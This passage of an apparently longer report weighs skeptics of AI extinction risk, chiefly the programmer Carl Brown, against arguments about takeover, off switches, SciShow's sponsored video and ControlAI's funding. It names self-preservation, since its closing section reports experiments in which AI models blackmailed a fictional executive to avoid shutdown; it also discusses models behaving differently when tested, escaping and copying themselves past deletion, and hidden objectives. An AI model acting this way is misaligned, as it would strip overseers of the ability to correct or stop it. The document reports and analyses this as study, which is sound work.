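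Others did worse, according to Todd (2026), who scored 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts underestimated it too. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, as things they promised within six months took between six and 18 months. Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, so he isn't a neutral judge, but he acknowledges that the forecasts he published in March 2025 for the end of 2026 were also too slow.

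### Pace and takeover

Later events have undercut Newport's evidence more than that of the other skeptics. In 2025 he wrote that the best coding models struggled to produce anything beyond basic demonstrations, but a year later Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code. His question about how far self-improvement can go is still open, because a 1.7-fold speed-up with humans in charge is far below Agent-4's 50-fold speed-up.

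AI Explained's narrator predicted that even by 2030, no model would be able to hack into AI servers, copy itself there and evade detection, on its own and at least 95 percent of the time. The narrator promised to admit being wrong if a model could do this by February 2027. Two OpenAI models have since beaten the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network, but the network had no active defenders, so the models didn't have to evade anyone.

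The forecasts Todd scored can't show whether an AI would try to take over. Superforecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve, but they might still be right that extinction is very unlikely. METR's score goes up when a model solves more problems, whatever the model's goals are. *AI 2027* could be right about every date up to August 2027 and still be wrong about Agent-4's goals in September. When Lifland and his co-authors write that companies are "not on track to align" a superhuman researcher, they are judging the alignment work, and METR's figures neither support nor contradict that judgment.

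The pace of AI progress still affects how much time people have to find out whether an AI is dangerous. Shapiro wants hard evidence before anyone acts, and in the scenario OpenBrain's executives do too. Their safety team has a worrying memo but no proof, and by then Agent-4 is making a year's progress every week.

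## Internet of Bugs: a programmer's case against AI doom

On October 13, 2025, the programmer Carl Brown posted an 18-minute YouTube video titled "No, AI Will Not Doom Us All." He has worked in software since the 1980s, at Amazon, IBM, Sun Microsystems and startups, according to freeCodeCamp (2026). The video gives his take on the "AI Doomer" movement, especially the thinking behind *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One chapter is titled "Stupidity of Scenarios you're supposed to believe". Brown lists *AI 2027* first among the video's sources.

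His channel, Internet of Bugs (2025), covers software careers, software quality and AI. It had 86,300 subscribers in early November 2025, and the doom video had 36,000 views. His most popular video, about an AI programmer called Devin, had about 540,000 views, so his viewers seem to come mainly for programming.

### Asteroids, airliners and Volkswagen

The first chapter after the introduction compares "Death from AI" with "Death From Above". For asteroids, Brown links to pages about Chicxulub, the crater from the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, and about spending on asteroid defense. For aircraft, he links to an article about how flying is safer than ever. He seems to think people should focus on the accidents that actually happen.

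An asteroid the size of the Chicxulub one hits Earth roughly once in 100 million years. If it killed all eight billion people, that would average 80 deaths a year, compared with the few hundred people killed in airline crashes in a typical year. On those figures, airline crashes deserve more attention, but the same reasoning applies to AI only if an AI catastrophe is about as unlikely as another Chicxulub. A 1 percent chance of extinction over the next hundred years averages 800,000 deaths a year. Geologists can count craters to estimate how often asteroids hit, but nobody has a comparable record for AI, so Brown needs some other reason to think the chance is tiny.

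Brown spends a little over a minute on the marketing argument, then compares "AI Fraud" with the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Volkswagen had installed software in about 11 million diesel cars to recognize when a car was being tested in a laboratory and cut its pollution until the test ended. Researchers exposed the company by measuring exhaust on the road. One of Brown's sources is a May 2025 article about former Volkswagen managers, four of whom had just been convicted by a German court. He lists it under "accountability", presumably to make the point that people committed the fraud and a court could punish them.

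That model makes sense for companies that lie about their products, but it fits less well when nobody intended the bad behavior. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the cheating code and knew what it did, but a language model could learn to behave differently during testing without anyone deciding that it should. Three days after Brown's video came out, Greenberg (2025) interviewed Nate Soares in *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* about how growing an AI differs from crafting one and what that means for accountability.

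The law could still hold the company liable, as it can when a car's brakes fail by accident. But no court would exist after an extinction, and courts are slow in any case. Volkswagen's fraud came out in 2015, and it took another ten years to convict those four managers.

The last chapter, "AI is Dangerous NOW", lasts only about a minute and a half, although the second half of the video's title is about "REAL AI Problems". Brown's examples are a man who poisoned himself with bromide after consulting ChatGPT, a self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian, an accident involving one of General Motors' Cruise robotaxis, chatbots posing as therapists, and a man whom New York police wrongly jailed because of facial recognition. In all five cases, the AI did its job badly, which is a kind of failure that accident investigators are good at dealing with. Safety researchers worry more about a system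 that does its job very well but has the wrong goal.

A later video, *Your Favorite Science YouTubers Are Wrong About AI*, attacks several science channels, and its description calls the extinction theory "unsupported nonsense". Brown's priorities there are disinformation, mass unemployment and human rights violations. Mass unemployment is a strange concern for someone who doubts AI's capabilities, because a machine usually has to be good at a job to take it from millions of people. Collier would answer that employers may replace people with machines that do the work badly.

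Within about two weeks, Brown posted a follow-up to the October video about a study that commenters had raised. In the title he calls it a "bad study from comments", placing the fault in the study rather than in his own video. He deserves some credit for spending almost seven minutes on it, since many viewers never read the comments. He also links to the follow-up from the later video.

### Can't somebody just turn it off?

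Brown spends about two and a half minutes on "The Last-Ditch Off-Button". The button is presumably the electricity supply, since his sources on power grids are an article about data centers' energy needs and a blackout tracker.

A language model is a file of numbers that does nothing until chips run it, and the chips need power. Safety researchers accept that. Blackouts are a poor example, though, because data centers have backup batteries and diesel generators. To switch off a data center, somebody has to get into the building or give orders to the people who run it.

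The argument gets stronger if it covers everything else the machines need. People deliver diesel for the generators and replace chips that burn out, so an AI that killed everyone today would soon stop working. This is a good reason to doubt that AI could exterminate us in the near future.

But needing electricians gives an AI a reason to keep them alive, not to obey them, and permanently losing control of it would also be an existential catastrophe. An AI could also wait until it no longer needed people, as it does in *AI 2027*. So the button has to work before machines can do without human labor, which requires people to notice the danger, stop every copy, manage without the system and accept the losses from shutting it down.

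People would easily notice an AI that attacked openly, but one that could foresee being shut down would have a reason to behave until a shutdown no longer worked. Volkswagen fooled regulators for years with software far simpler than any chatbot.

Although he has a video called "'AI Safety' is a scam," Brown (2025) used *Internet of Bugs Newsletter* to recommend a paper about auditing a model's alignment. Researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it. Three of the teams found the objective, which is some evidence that people can catch hidden behavior. Brown had been worrying about attackers who plant secret behavior in models, and he wrote that the paper made him feel "a little bit better (just a little bit, though)".

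Real systems also make clumsy mistakes. CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?* (2026) covers fears that followed multiple incidents of AI agents going rogue, which the public knows about because somebody caught them. A programmer would expect this because complicated plans rarely work the first time. An AI's first attempt to escape would probably fail and serve as a warning. This is the best argument for the off switch, but it depends on AI systems making visible mistakes before they get good at hiding them, and on people acting on the warning.

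Wright (2026), in *AI Could Soon Feed On Smart Devices Like a 'Digital Slime Mold'*, reports on Anthropic's research into a separate problem, AI that could copy itself from one internet-connected device to the next. Anthropic found that such a system could be months away, but security in the experiments was lax and Anthropic didn't build a fully autonomous version.

The largest models also can't hide in household devices such as smart refrigerators. A model made of a trillion numbers, at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and needs at least a server full of expensive chips to run at a useful speed. However, data centers around the world have many servers that could run it.

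But suppose 10,000 copies are running and engineers find 99.9 percent of them. Ten are left, and if every copy makes one new copy a day, there will be 10,000 again in ten days. Meanwhile, the engineers would be fixing the security holes that let the copies in. Whether the AI died out would depend, as in an epidemic, on whether they deleted copies faster than new ones appeared, so "off button" is a misleading name for this work. Some companies also publish their models for anyone to download. Those models don't need to escape, because thousands of people already have copies and nobody has a list of them.

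Brown knows how much damage it can do when important software suddenly stops. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. Internet of Bugs has a 24-minute video about how developers could have prevented it. Companies that had handed their payments or customer service to an AI would face similar trouble if a government ordered a shutdown. They could keep trained staff in reserve, but that would mean paying them every year for an emergency that may never come.

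Finally, somebody has to give the order to stop a system, probably on uncertain evidence. An executive who stops a harmless system loses revenue and customers, and rivals catch up. If the executive leaves a dangerous one running, most of the harm falls on other people. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 shows that a company will sometimes stop anyway, and according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company can now halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. But OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of models, which is much easier than withdrawing a product that businesses depend on.

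Skeptics like to multiply the probabilities in the argument for doom, and they should do the same for the off switch. If it depends on four steps, including noticing the danger and stopping every copy, and each has a 90 percent chance of success once the earlier steps have succeeded, all four succeed about 66 percent of the time. An off switch that worked two times in three would be useful, but it wouldn't eliminate the danger.

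### From bad code to low risk

Brown's doubts about extinction seem to come from his experience with AI as a programmer. Devin's makers advertised it as the first AI software engineer and said it had done paid jobs on the freelance site Upwork, which Brown calls a "lie" in the title of his most popular video. When the makers of another agent, Manus, also claimed freelance work in March 2025, he looked for an example. He found one video in which Manus wrote a short program to turn a data file into a spreadsheet, a job worth about $10, and he saw no attempt to check whether the answers were right.

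Brown argues that AI is good at repeating what it has memorized and bad at judgment, or at anything it has seen few examples of. He cites a study in which language models completed bug-prone code, and about 44 percent of the bugs they produced were identical to ones that programmers had since fixed. He still calls AI "fantastic" for a quick prototype that a programmer will take apart, learn from and throw away.

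He has applied the same doubts to alignment, a problem whose name he hates. In April 2025 he linked to an article about MIT research that found no model had consistent preferences and that rewording a question could completely change the views it expressed. A system without steady preferences is unlikely to carry out a long plot, but its makers also can't count on it to keep pursuing their goals. In the title "ChatGPT is too basic to 'scheme' or 'cheat,'" Brown argues most plainly that AI is safe because it is weak.

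Bryan Cantrill and Adam Leventhal, who work at the computer company Oxide, made a similar argument two years earlier. In their podcast episode *Okay, Doomer*, Cantrill and Leventhal (2023) argued that the hardware and systems doomers imagine are incredibly hard to get right. They wanted to see AI help them with that work before they worried about becoming obsolete. Later that year, in the conference talk *Intelligence is not Enough*, Cantrill (2023) answered people who wanted to pause AI research.

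The argument is roughly that AI companies have put enormous effort into programming, but professional programmers can see that the results are poor. Since taking over the world would be much harder than writing reliable software, the conclusion is that a machine that fails at the programmer's job can't be dangerous.

That was a reasonable argument about the AI of 2023, but it can't justify "never". It also assumes that a system's abilities rise and fall together, when a model can fall short as an employee and still be good at hacking. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on its own staff's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent. Yet Astra was one of two models that broke into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network.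 It succeeded in every completed run, at a median cost of $168, though its safeguards were off and nobody was defending the network.

Programmers also work in a trade where nearly everything has to be right. If a payroll system has 30 parts that must all work, and each has a 90 percent chance of working, the whole system works about 4 percent of the time. But a burglar who has a 10 percent chance of getting into any one house and tries 30 houses will get into at least one about 96 percent of the time. An AI this unreliable would be hopeless at payroll but quite good at the kinds of hacking and fraud where an attacker can keep trying.

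A takeover would be more like payroll in that it would need a long series of steps to work. People would also be trying to stop it. Cantrill and Leventhal are right that such projects are hard, so their argument is stronger against warnings of extinction than against warnings of ordinary crime.

AI can be dangerous without taking over, so the inference contradicts Brown's own list of harms, which mostly come from AI performing badly. The harm is greater in *Slopworld 2035*, a story posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, where AI that is dumber than people disempowers and destroys humanity because of hype, greed and overconfidence. The post warns that this probably won't happen, and it also dismisses the usual scenarios about superhuman AI.

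Newport, another skeptic, doesn't find weak AI reassuring either. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, he calls OpenAI negligent for how it pursued progress on a hacking test, and compares this to putting a fleet of experimental self-driving cars on the highway in the hope that one will avoid crashing long enough to win a contest.

### How the programming claims look in 2026

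In March 2025, after JPMorgan said that an AI assistant had made its engineers up to 20 percent more efficient, Brown asked how anyone could know. He suggested measuring efficiency by taking the tasks a programmer completes, subtracting the "technical debt" (the extra work that hasty code causes later) and dividing by the time taken. Technical debt is very hard to measure, and some of it becomes apparent only when bugs appear months later. He expected companies that relied heavily on AI to accumulate a lot of it.

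Anthropic's figures for 2026 are much more dramatic than JPMorgan's. The company reported that Claude wrote over 90 percent of its code contributions in September and that each engineer was contributing more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. This is hard to reconcile with a tool that can only repeat what it has memorized. But Brown would point out that the amount of code doesn't measure its quality, and it doesn't measure how many tasks were finished either.

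Research by economists gives him some support. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no matching rise in downloads.

Writing code is only part of making software, which could explain the gap. If coding takes up 36 percent of the time needed for a release and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, the whole job takes 77 percent as long, so a team can release 30 percent more. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the team could release only 56 percent more, because people would still have to decide what to build, test it and persuade customers to use it.

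*Let’s talk about LLMs*, a programmer's essay from April 2026, returns to the classic version of this argument, Fred Brooks's "No Silver Bullet". Brooks predicted in 1986 that no single invention would make programmers ten times as productive within a decade. He thought the hard part was working out exactly what a program should do, and that better tools mostly helped with the rest of the work. His argument limits the gains from AI only while AI helps with nothing beyond that other work. If AI also learns to choose what to build and to test the result, the remaining 64 percent starts to shrink.

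Epoch's tests suggest that it hadn't got there by November. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans. This closely matches Brown's complaint about judgment. However, two Claude models reached a contractor's level on one task, analyzing a data center. Brown's claim about memorizing holds up less well, given the new proofs AI found in 2026.

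Some programmers have changed their minds, in both directions. Brown said in a 2024 video that a coding AI like Devin could "NEVER" replace experienced software engineers. That autumn, after OpenAI released its o1 model, he made another called "ChatGPT-O1 Changes Programming as a Profession. I really hated saying that." The two claims are compatible, since a profession can change without disappearing, but the second was plainly a concession. He hasn't dropped his larger complaint, and in July 2026 he was still describing his work as explaining the reality of AI to people "inundated by Hype".

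The programmer Simon Willison places the turning point in November 2025, when GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 came out, a month after Brown's doom video. In *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny’s Podcast*, Willison (2026) says testing has become the bottleneck and he can no longer estimate how long software will take to write. He treats software engineers as bellwethers for other people who work with information.

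By contrast, an engineer told Newport in *On AI Coding and Its Discontents* that using AI agents had given him worse quality problems than at any other time in his career. The code looked reasonable but contained bugs that were hard to spot, and he was tempted to skip the review because other people's code is so hard to understand. He now writes most of his code by hand and uses language models only for narrow or annoying tasks.

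Brown proposed his own test in April 2025, after the head of the startup investor Y Combinator said that AI had written 95 percent of the code at about a quarter of its current companies. Slightly more than half of Y Combinator's companies survive for ten years, and Brown guessed that a smaller share of this group would. Nobody can check his guess until 2035.

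## The dispute over SciShow's sponsored AI video

Carl Brown has also criticized SciShow, a much bigger channel than his own, with more than eight million subscribers. In late 2025 SciShow released "We've Lost Control of AI", presented by Hank Green and paid for by ControlAI, a British nonprofit that wants governments to ban superintelligence. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, the video had 1.8 million views by April 2026. The videos on ControlAI's own channel had received just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026.

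According to a blogger's notes in *Zebras all the way down* on fromjason.xyz, Green described AI as computer code that can mimic a person's agency without anyone really knowing how. He cited the 2023 Statement on AI Risk and ended by recommending ControlAI, whose online tools help people write to their politicians.

Brown soon answered with *SciShow Is Lying to You about AI. Here are the receipts*, which runs about 13 minutes. He called SciShow's comparison between AI and the Manhattan Project factually incorrect and disputed Green's claims about a mathematics competition and a bioweapons test. He also accused ControlAI of distracting people from real problems with hypothetical ones.

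Another of his videos, *Your Favorite Science YouTubers Are Wrong About AI*, also criticizes the channels Kurzgesagt and Kyle Hill. Brown spends about two and a half minutes on the claim that AI could be lethal and about six on who is behind the videos. A forum user who agrees with him, corbin, remarked that Brown was too busy looking for who was paying. Brown also accuses the channels of presenting AI as inevitable, which is an odd complaint because the sponsor of SciShow's video wants viewers to help stop it.

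*Hank Green And The Fantastical Tales of God AIs*, published on the blog fromjason.xyz on December 3, 2025, sets out the written case against Green. The blogger was visiting Savannah, Georgia, where guides tell tourists ghost stories outside mansions that once held enslaved people. The blogger sees AI doom as the same kind of story, a thrilling tale that distracts people from real harm, but admits they don't know whether Green realizes this.

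Green's views are closer to his critics' than the video suggests. In April 2026 he told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he takes a range of views seriously but leans toward "it's silly to think AI would kill us", and described himself as very optimistic. He pointed to unsponsored interviews on his personal channel with critics of AI hype, Bernie Sanders, and a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Hank Green on AI's Real Danger, Who Controls How We See Reality*, a third-party summary of one of his videos, gives his main worry as the power of a few companies to shape how billions of people understand the world.

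### The Manhattan Project, the Olympiad and the bioweapons test

Brown's dates suggest that his objection to the Manhattan Project comparison is about speed. Niels Bohr announced the discovery of nuclear fission in January 1939, the Manhattan Project began in June 1942, and the United States bombed Hiroshima in August 1945, six and a half years after Bohr's announcement. ChatGPT came out 79 years after researchers described the first artificial neural networks in 1943.

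AI has been slow by those dates. But it looks slightly faster than the bomb if the count starts in 2017, when Google researchers published the transformer design, because ChatGPT came out less than five and a half years later. Nuclear weapons also look slower if the count starts with the discovery of the neutron in 1932, which Brown also lists. It isn't obvious where either count should end, since releasing a chatbot is not equivalent to destroying a city. Brown is right that physicists moved astonishingly fast, but the comparison he calls a lie is debatable.

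The rapid development of the atomic bomb doesn't make AI any safer either. Countries didn't sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1968, 23 years after Hiroshima. ControlAI wants an agreement on superintelligence before anyone builds it, and the nuclear example suggests that governments would have to hurry.

Brown spends less than half a minute on the charge about the International Mathematical Olympiad. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had scored 35 out of 42 on that year's problems, enough for a gold medal. Former medalists, rather than the Olympiad's own graders, had marked the answers for OpenAI. Brown cites an article about the organizers rebuking the company. He is right that this wasn't an official medal, and a science channel ought to explain who did the marking.

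But two days after OpenAI's announcement, Google DeepMind reported the same score for its own model, and this time the Olympiad's graders had marked the work. So a viewer who concluded that AI could solve Olympiad problems at gold-medal level was right. The question has been mostly of historical interest since the proofs of 2026.

Brown has a better point about the bioweapons test, which he calls a misleading example of alignment. He cites Anthropic's published summary of its tests on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and objects that the company had disabled Claude's safeguards for the test Green describes. Testers do this because they can't measure how much a model could help somebody make a weapon if it refuses to discuss the subject. A model that helps after its makers have removed the refusals is doing what they asked, so it isn't an example of an AI pursuing its own goals.

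The result can still be alarming, because users sometimes talk a model out of refusing, and anyone who stole the model could remove its safeguards too. It is evidence about misuse by people, and Green needed to tell viewers that the safeguards were off so they could understand this.

### The missing "extinction"

Green also left out the word "extinction" from the 2023 statement, which begins, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". According to notes on fromjason.xyz, he spoke of "addressing the risk of AI" and began quoting at "should be a global priority". If the notes are accurate, he paraphrased the opening and didn't alter a quotation. Even so, without that word, a viewer could have thought the signatories were warning about fake videos or lost jobs.

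The blogger suggests that Green may have left out the word "extinction" to spare his viewers anxiety, to worry them just enough that they would click through to ControlAI, or because he was embarrassed. ControlAI's own page uses the word three times. The omission made the video milder than its source and milder than its sponsor prefers to be. Miotti (2026), who founded ControlAI, writes that the group informs people about the risk "without mincing words". A sponsor dictating a scare story would probably have kept the word "extinction".

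### Who signed the two statements

Brown thinks SciShow's "biggest omission" was the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025. Its signatories want governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do and what nobody may use it for. fromjason.xyz goes further and calls this the "actual statement" that Nobel laureates signed. By its account, the 2023 statement that Green cited was signed by company executives but not by multiple laureates.

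The published lists don't support this. The table compares the leading signatories on the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* with those on the Red Lines website.

| Signatory | 2023 statement | Red Lines call |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton (Nobel Prize in Physics, 2024) | Listed | Listed |
| Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind (Nobel Prize in Chemistry, 2024) | Listed | Not listed |
| Jennifer Doudna, John Hopfield, Maria Ressa and eight more with a Nobel connection | Not listed | Listed |
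| Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic | Listed | Not listed |
| Wojciech Zaremba, co-founder of OpenAI | Listed | Listed |
| Dan Hendrycks, head of the Center for AI Safety | Listed | Listed |

Green could truthfully say "Nobel Prize winners" because two signers of the 2023 statement, Hinton and Hassabis, had won by the time he made the video, though neither had when they signed. Brown's source list names Hinton as a signer of both the statement and the Red Lines call but leaves out Hassabis. The statement is more than two years older than the call, so it can't be the cut-down version that the blogger implies it is.

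The critics are right that many more laureates support the Red Lines call. Twelve people on its list have a share in a Nobel Prize, three of them only through organizations that won the peace prize. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* counted ten at the launch.

Green may also have made a mistake. In the blogger's draft notes, Green says "Nobel Peace Prize winners", although the published essay has only "Nobel Prize winners". If the notes are right, he named the wrong prize, since Hinton won for physics and Hassabis for chemistry. Two Peace Prize winners, Ressa and Juan Manuel Santos, did sign the Red Lines call, so he might have confused the two documents.

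Brown and the blogger prefer the Red Lines call because it is about pandemics, disinformation, unemployment and human rights, and doesn't mention extinction. The call is more specific, but its signatories also come close to describing existential risk when they write that AI could soon far surpass human abilities and that many experts expect meaningful human control to become increasingly difficult in the coming years.

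People and groups the blogger distrusts also signed the Red Lines call. The Center for AI Safety and the protest group PauseAI signed as organizations, and OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's head of information security signed as well. If signatures from AI companies make the 2023 statement suspect, the Red Lines call is suspect for the same reason.

### ControlAI's money and its demands

Brown had looked into ControlAI because the group once approached him about working together. The blog fromjason.xyz quotes him as saying the group felt like "a propaganda arm of the AI industry". The blogger agrees but concedes that it is hard to tell who funds ControlAI.

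ControlAI's funding is still hard to trace. In the Bundestag lobby register (2026), where groups that lobby the German parliament must enroll, ControlAI reported between €110,001 and €120,000 in donations from February to December 2025. It said the whole amount came from one organization, Secure Future Research, with no conditions attached. The entry gives a Washington address and seems to cover only the American branch. ControlAI had nearly 15 staff and was sponsoring large YouTube channels, so it must have had other money.

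According to its *About Us* page, ControlAI is a nonprofit company in Britain and a 501(c)(4) in the United States. A 501(c)(4) is a type of nonprofit that can lobby freely and doesn't have to name its donors publicly, but ControlAI could still choose to name them, since it asks millions of viewers to trust it.

The blogger does find links between the industry and another group, the Center for AI Safety, which has received money from organizations financed by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that both men also invested early in Anthropic. Viewers have reason to care about that conflict of interest, but the blogger offers no evidence that either man funds ControlAI.

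ControlAI's demands are much easier to establish, and they are hostile to the companies. *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, by Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, calls for an international prohibition on developing superintelligence, which OpenAI and its rivals are openly trying to build. Miotti wants countries to enforce the prohibition with inspections and sanctions, as they do with nuclear weapons.

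The group has also attacked the companies' milder proposals. Before the British government's AI summit in 2023, companies were promoting "responsible scaling", in which a developer keeps building stronger models and promises to add safeguards as it goes. ControlAI campaigned to stop the summit from endorsing this, and its *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling* describes the result as a success. According to the Longterm Wiki, ControlAI also keeps a collection called "Artificial Guarantees" of promises that AI companies have broken.

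ControlAI has worked on at least one present harm, deepfakes, although Brown and the blogger accuse it of distracting people from such harms. ControlAI's *Campaign against Deepfakes* reports that 64 British legislators backed the group's proposal to ban them. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Control AI* connects the group's American lobbying with three bills on fake images and AI fraud.

The industry's actual political groups want something very different. Transformer's *AI embraces crypto's dirty politics* describes the launch of Leading the Future, a network of political action committees that raise money to influence elections. Its aim was to discourage AI regulation, and it started with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. The annual budget ControlAI hopes for is less than half that.

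Kokotajlo told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many people in AI safety risk being "too cozy with AI companies" and too reluctant to propose anything that would really hurt them. That criticism would be fair for some groups, but it is hard to apply to one that wants to outlaw the companies' main project.

Brown could instead use the marketing argument and say that ControlAI helps the companies unintentionally. This is possible, but the same argument would make every campaign against a powerful technology an advertisement for it. Unintentional help also would not make ControlAI a "propaganda arm," since that term implies working for somebody.

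### Regulatory capture and open models

The blogger's more serious argument is that frightening people about AI leads to regulation that favors large companies. In this account, executives tell Congress that AI could be catastrophic, and Congress then requires a license for powerful models, with audits and other conditions attached. An audit costing $5 million is 0.05% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year, but half of revenue for one that takes in $10 million. Large companies pay for the audits while small ones give up, which leaves the public with fewer choices.

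Open models are the hardest case because anybody can download and alter them, and their makers can't recall the copies or keep the safeguards on. A license that required makers to do either would make open publication illegal, and companies that charge for their models would lose free competitors. The blogger says ControlAI is lobbying Congress for licenses that would have this effect.

The argument fitted the events of 2023 fairly well. In May, Altman told the Senate that he favored a licensing agency for the most capable models, and a few weeks later he signed the extinction statement. But the companies have since spent heavily to oppose that kind of regulation. The industry's political groups, the largest of which is Leading the Future, have raised more than $200 million, according to an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's official website.

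Anthropic is the exception. It opposes Leading the Future and supports Public First, a rival effort to elect politicians who favor AI safeguards, according to Built In's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026*. *The Influence Machine* puts Anthropic's contribution at $20 million. Anyone worried about regulatory capture has reason to look closely at the rules Anthropic supports, because a company can profit from a rule it sincerely believes in.

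The blogger accuses frightened people of serving big tech. Leading the Future and its allies have adapted this argument. Political groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and other technology investors now say that "doomers" are promoting rules that would favor Anthropic, one of their backers' competitors. Either accusation could still be true, but big tech companies don't share a single plan.

The blogger also says that the Center for AI Safety's legislative goals resemble those of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In 2024, however, the center's lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophe. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Anthropic favored it only after legislators had weakened it. The governor vetoed it.

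The blogger expects that companies will promise exceptions for open models and that these exceptions will never materialize, but some already exist. The European Union's AI Act exempts open models from part of its paperwork unless they pose a "systemic risk", and a 2025 California law applies its strictest requirements only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These exceptions may prove too narrow, especially as open models get stronger.

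Unlike a license, a ban on superintelligence would let nobody buy permission to build it, so the large companies would lose what their investors are paying for. But they might keep an advantage over newcomers. OpenAI and Anthropic could go on selling their existing models, while a newcomer trying to overtake them with a much better one would be breaking the law. A ban could therefore keep today's leaders ahead, and its supporters should explain how they would prevent that.

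The bioweapons test that Brown criticized also illustrates a reason other than profit to restrict some open models. Anthropic switched off Claude's safeguards in a controlled experiment, but anyone with enough technical skill can do the same to an open model at home. If that model could give real help with a weapon, making it free would not reduce the danger.

This has to be weighed against the benefits of openness. Independent researchers can study an open model without asking a company's permission, and a handful of firms can't control access to it. Licensing in one country would also do little about open models from other countries. Many of the best are Chinese, and one of their makers, Z.ai, signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. The blogger is right that strict licensing could hurt open models, but that doesn't mean the people who propose it are protecting Anthropic's profits or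 that the danger is invented.

### What a sponsored video owes its viewers

SciShow credited ControlAI, which is how the critics knew whom to investigate. That credit alone makes it more honest than the offer from undisclosed funders that Hossenfelder described, and more open than much political content. WIRED (2026) reports that many influencers don't always disclose who is funding them. The pro-industry group Build American AI gave creators sample lines in which an influencer has "just learned" that China is trying hard to beat the United States at AI, so a viewer would think the influencer had discovered this independently.

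Still, a credit is a low standard for a video like this one. American regulators expect paid endorsers to make the payment obvious, and YouTube requires creators to declare paid promotions, but these rules deal mainly with products. The blog fromjason.xyz contrasts the video with a technology reviewer's iPad video that includes an advertisement for a screen protector, which viewers can skip. ControlAI paid for a video about its own cause, so in the blogger's words "the video itself is the advertisement."

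The usual labels don't make an outside group's role in a video very clear. SciShow had earlier made *AI Doesn't Need To Be Self-Aware To Be Dangerous* "in partnership with" the Future of Life Institute, which could mean money, scientific advice or control of the script. The description of MinuteEarth's *Three Specific Ways AI Could Kill Us All* opens by directing viewers to ControlAI's campaign page to "prevent the AI apocalypse".

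Miotti counts 14 videos that ControlAI worked on with creators up to January 2026, on channels with more than 20 million subscribers in total. He also reports that over 30,000 people in Britain and America have used ControlAI's tools to contact their lawmakers. Unlike a company advertising razors on YouTube, ControlAI wants viewers to help change the law, so they should hear at the start what change it wants.

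Viewers should also know who had the last word on the script. Rational Animations disclosed this properly for a video it made with ControlAI, though in a forum post that most viewers won't have read. It explained that one of its writers and Miotti had adapted the script together from a longer text, with extensive feedback from ControlAI. Anyone who reads that knows the video presents ControlAI's case and can judge it accordingly.

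The most useful disclosure SciShow could have made was Green's own opinion. He was presenting a paid warning about AI while leaning toward the view that it is silly to think AI would kill us. There is nothing wrong with explaining an argument you don't accept, and teachers do it all the time, but viewers trust Green personally and would have listened differently if he had said he wasn't convinced.

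Since then, Hank and John Green have turned Complexly, the company that makes SciShow, into a nonprofit. They made the change in February 2026, partly to escape pressure from outside shareholders, according to Tubefilter's *Hank and John Green are cultivating trust by turning their production company* (2026). Complexly still needs sponsors, and a campaign group may seem a more natural partner for a nonprofit than a razor company does.

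A researcher writing for UTS (2026), an Australian university, argues that YouTubers should have the same legal protections as journalists, and finds that many already follow ethical standards, usually unwritten ones. If YouTubers want those protections, it seems reasonable to expect them to separate their content from advertising, much as newspapers do.

Green's viewers care about how he makes his videos. Rogelberg (2026) reported in Fortune that in August 2026 Green apologized for using AI in preparing them and said he would step back from producing so much. Fans had attributed the line "I appreciate the pushback" to a chatbot. According to Scientific American, a chatbot did not write it, but Green was worried about how heavily he had come to rely on AI earlier in the process. Plagiarism Today's *The Hank Green AI Controversy* (2026) attributes the anger to the Green brothers' reputation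 for being open and human. People who object to a chatbot's undisclosed help with a script would presumably also want to know about a lobbying group's help.

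## Debunkings of reports that AI models misbehave

Brown objected to SciShow's bioweapons example because Anthropic had switched off Claude's safeguards for the test. Skeptics make a similar complaint about a more famous Anthropic experiment, in which AI models blackmailed an executive. The first version appeared in May 2025 in the system card for Claude Opus 4. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic gave the model a job in a fictional company, where it came to expect that engineers would shut it down. It often threatened to reveal private information about them.

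A month later, Anthropic and several outside researchers tried the idea on 16 models from different companies. Each model worked as an assistant with a mission to pursue and access to a fictional company's email. The emails showed that an executive called Kyle was about to shut the model down and was having an affair. Every model blackmailed him in at least some runs. According to Fortune (2025), Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent.

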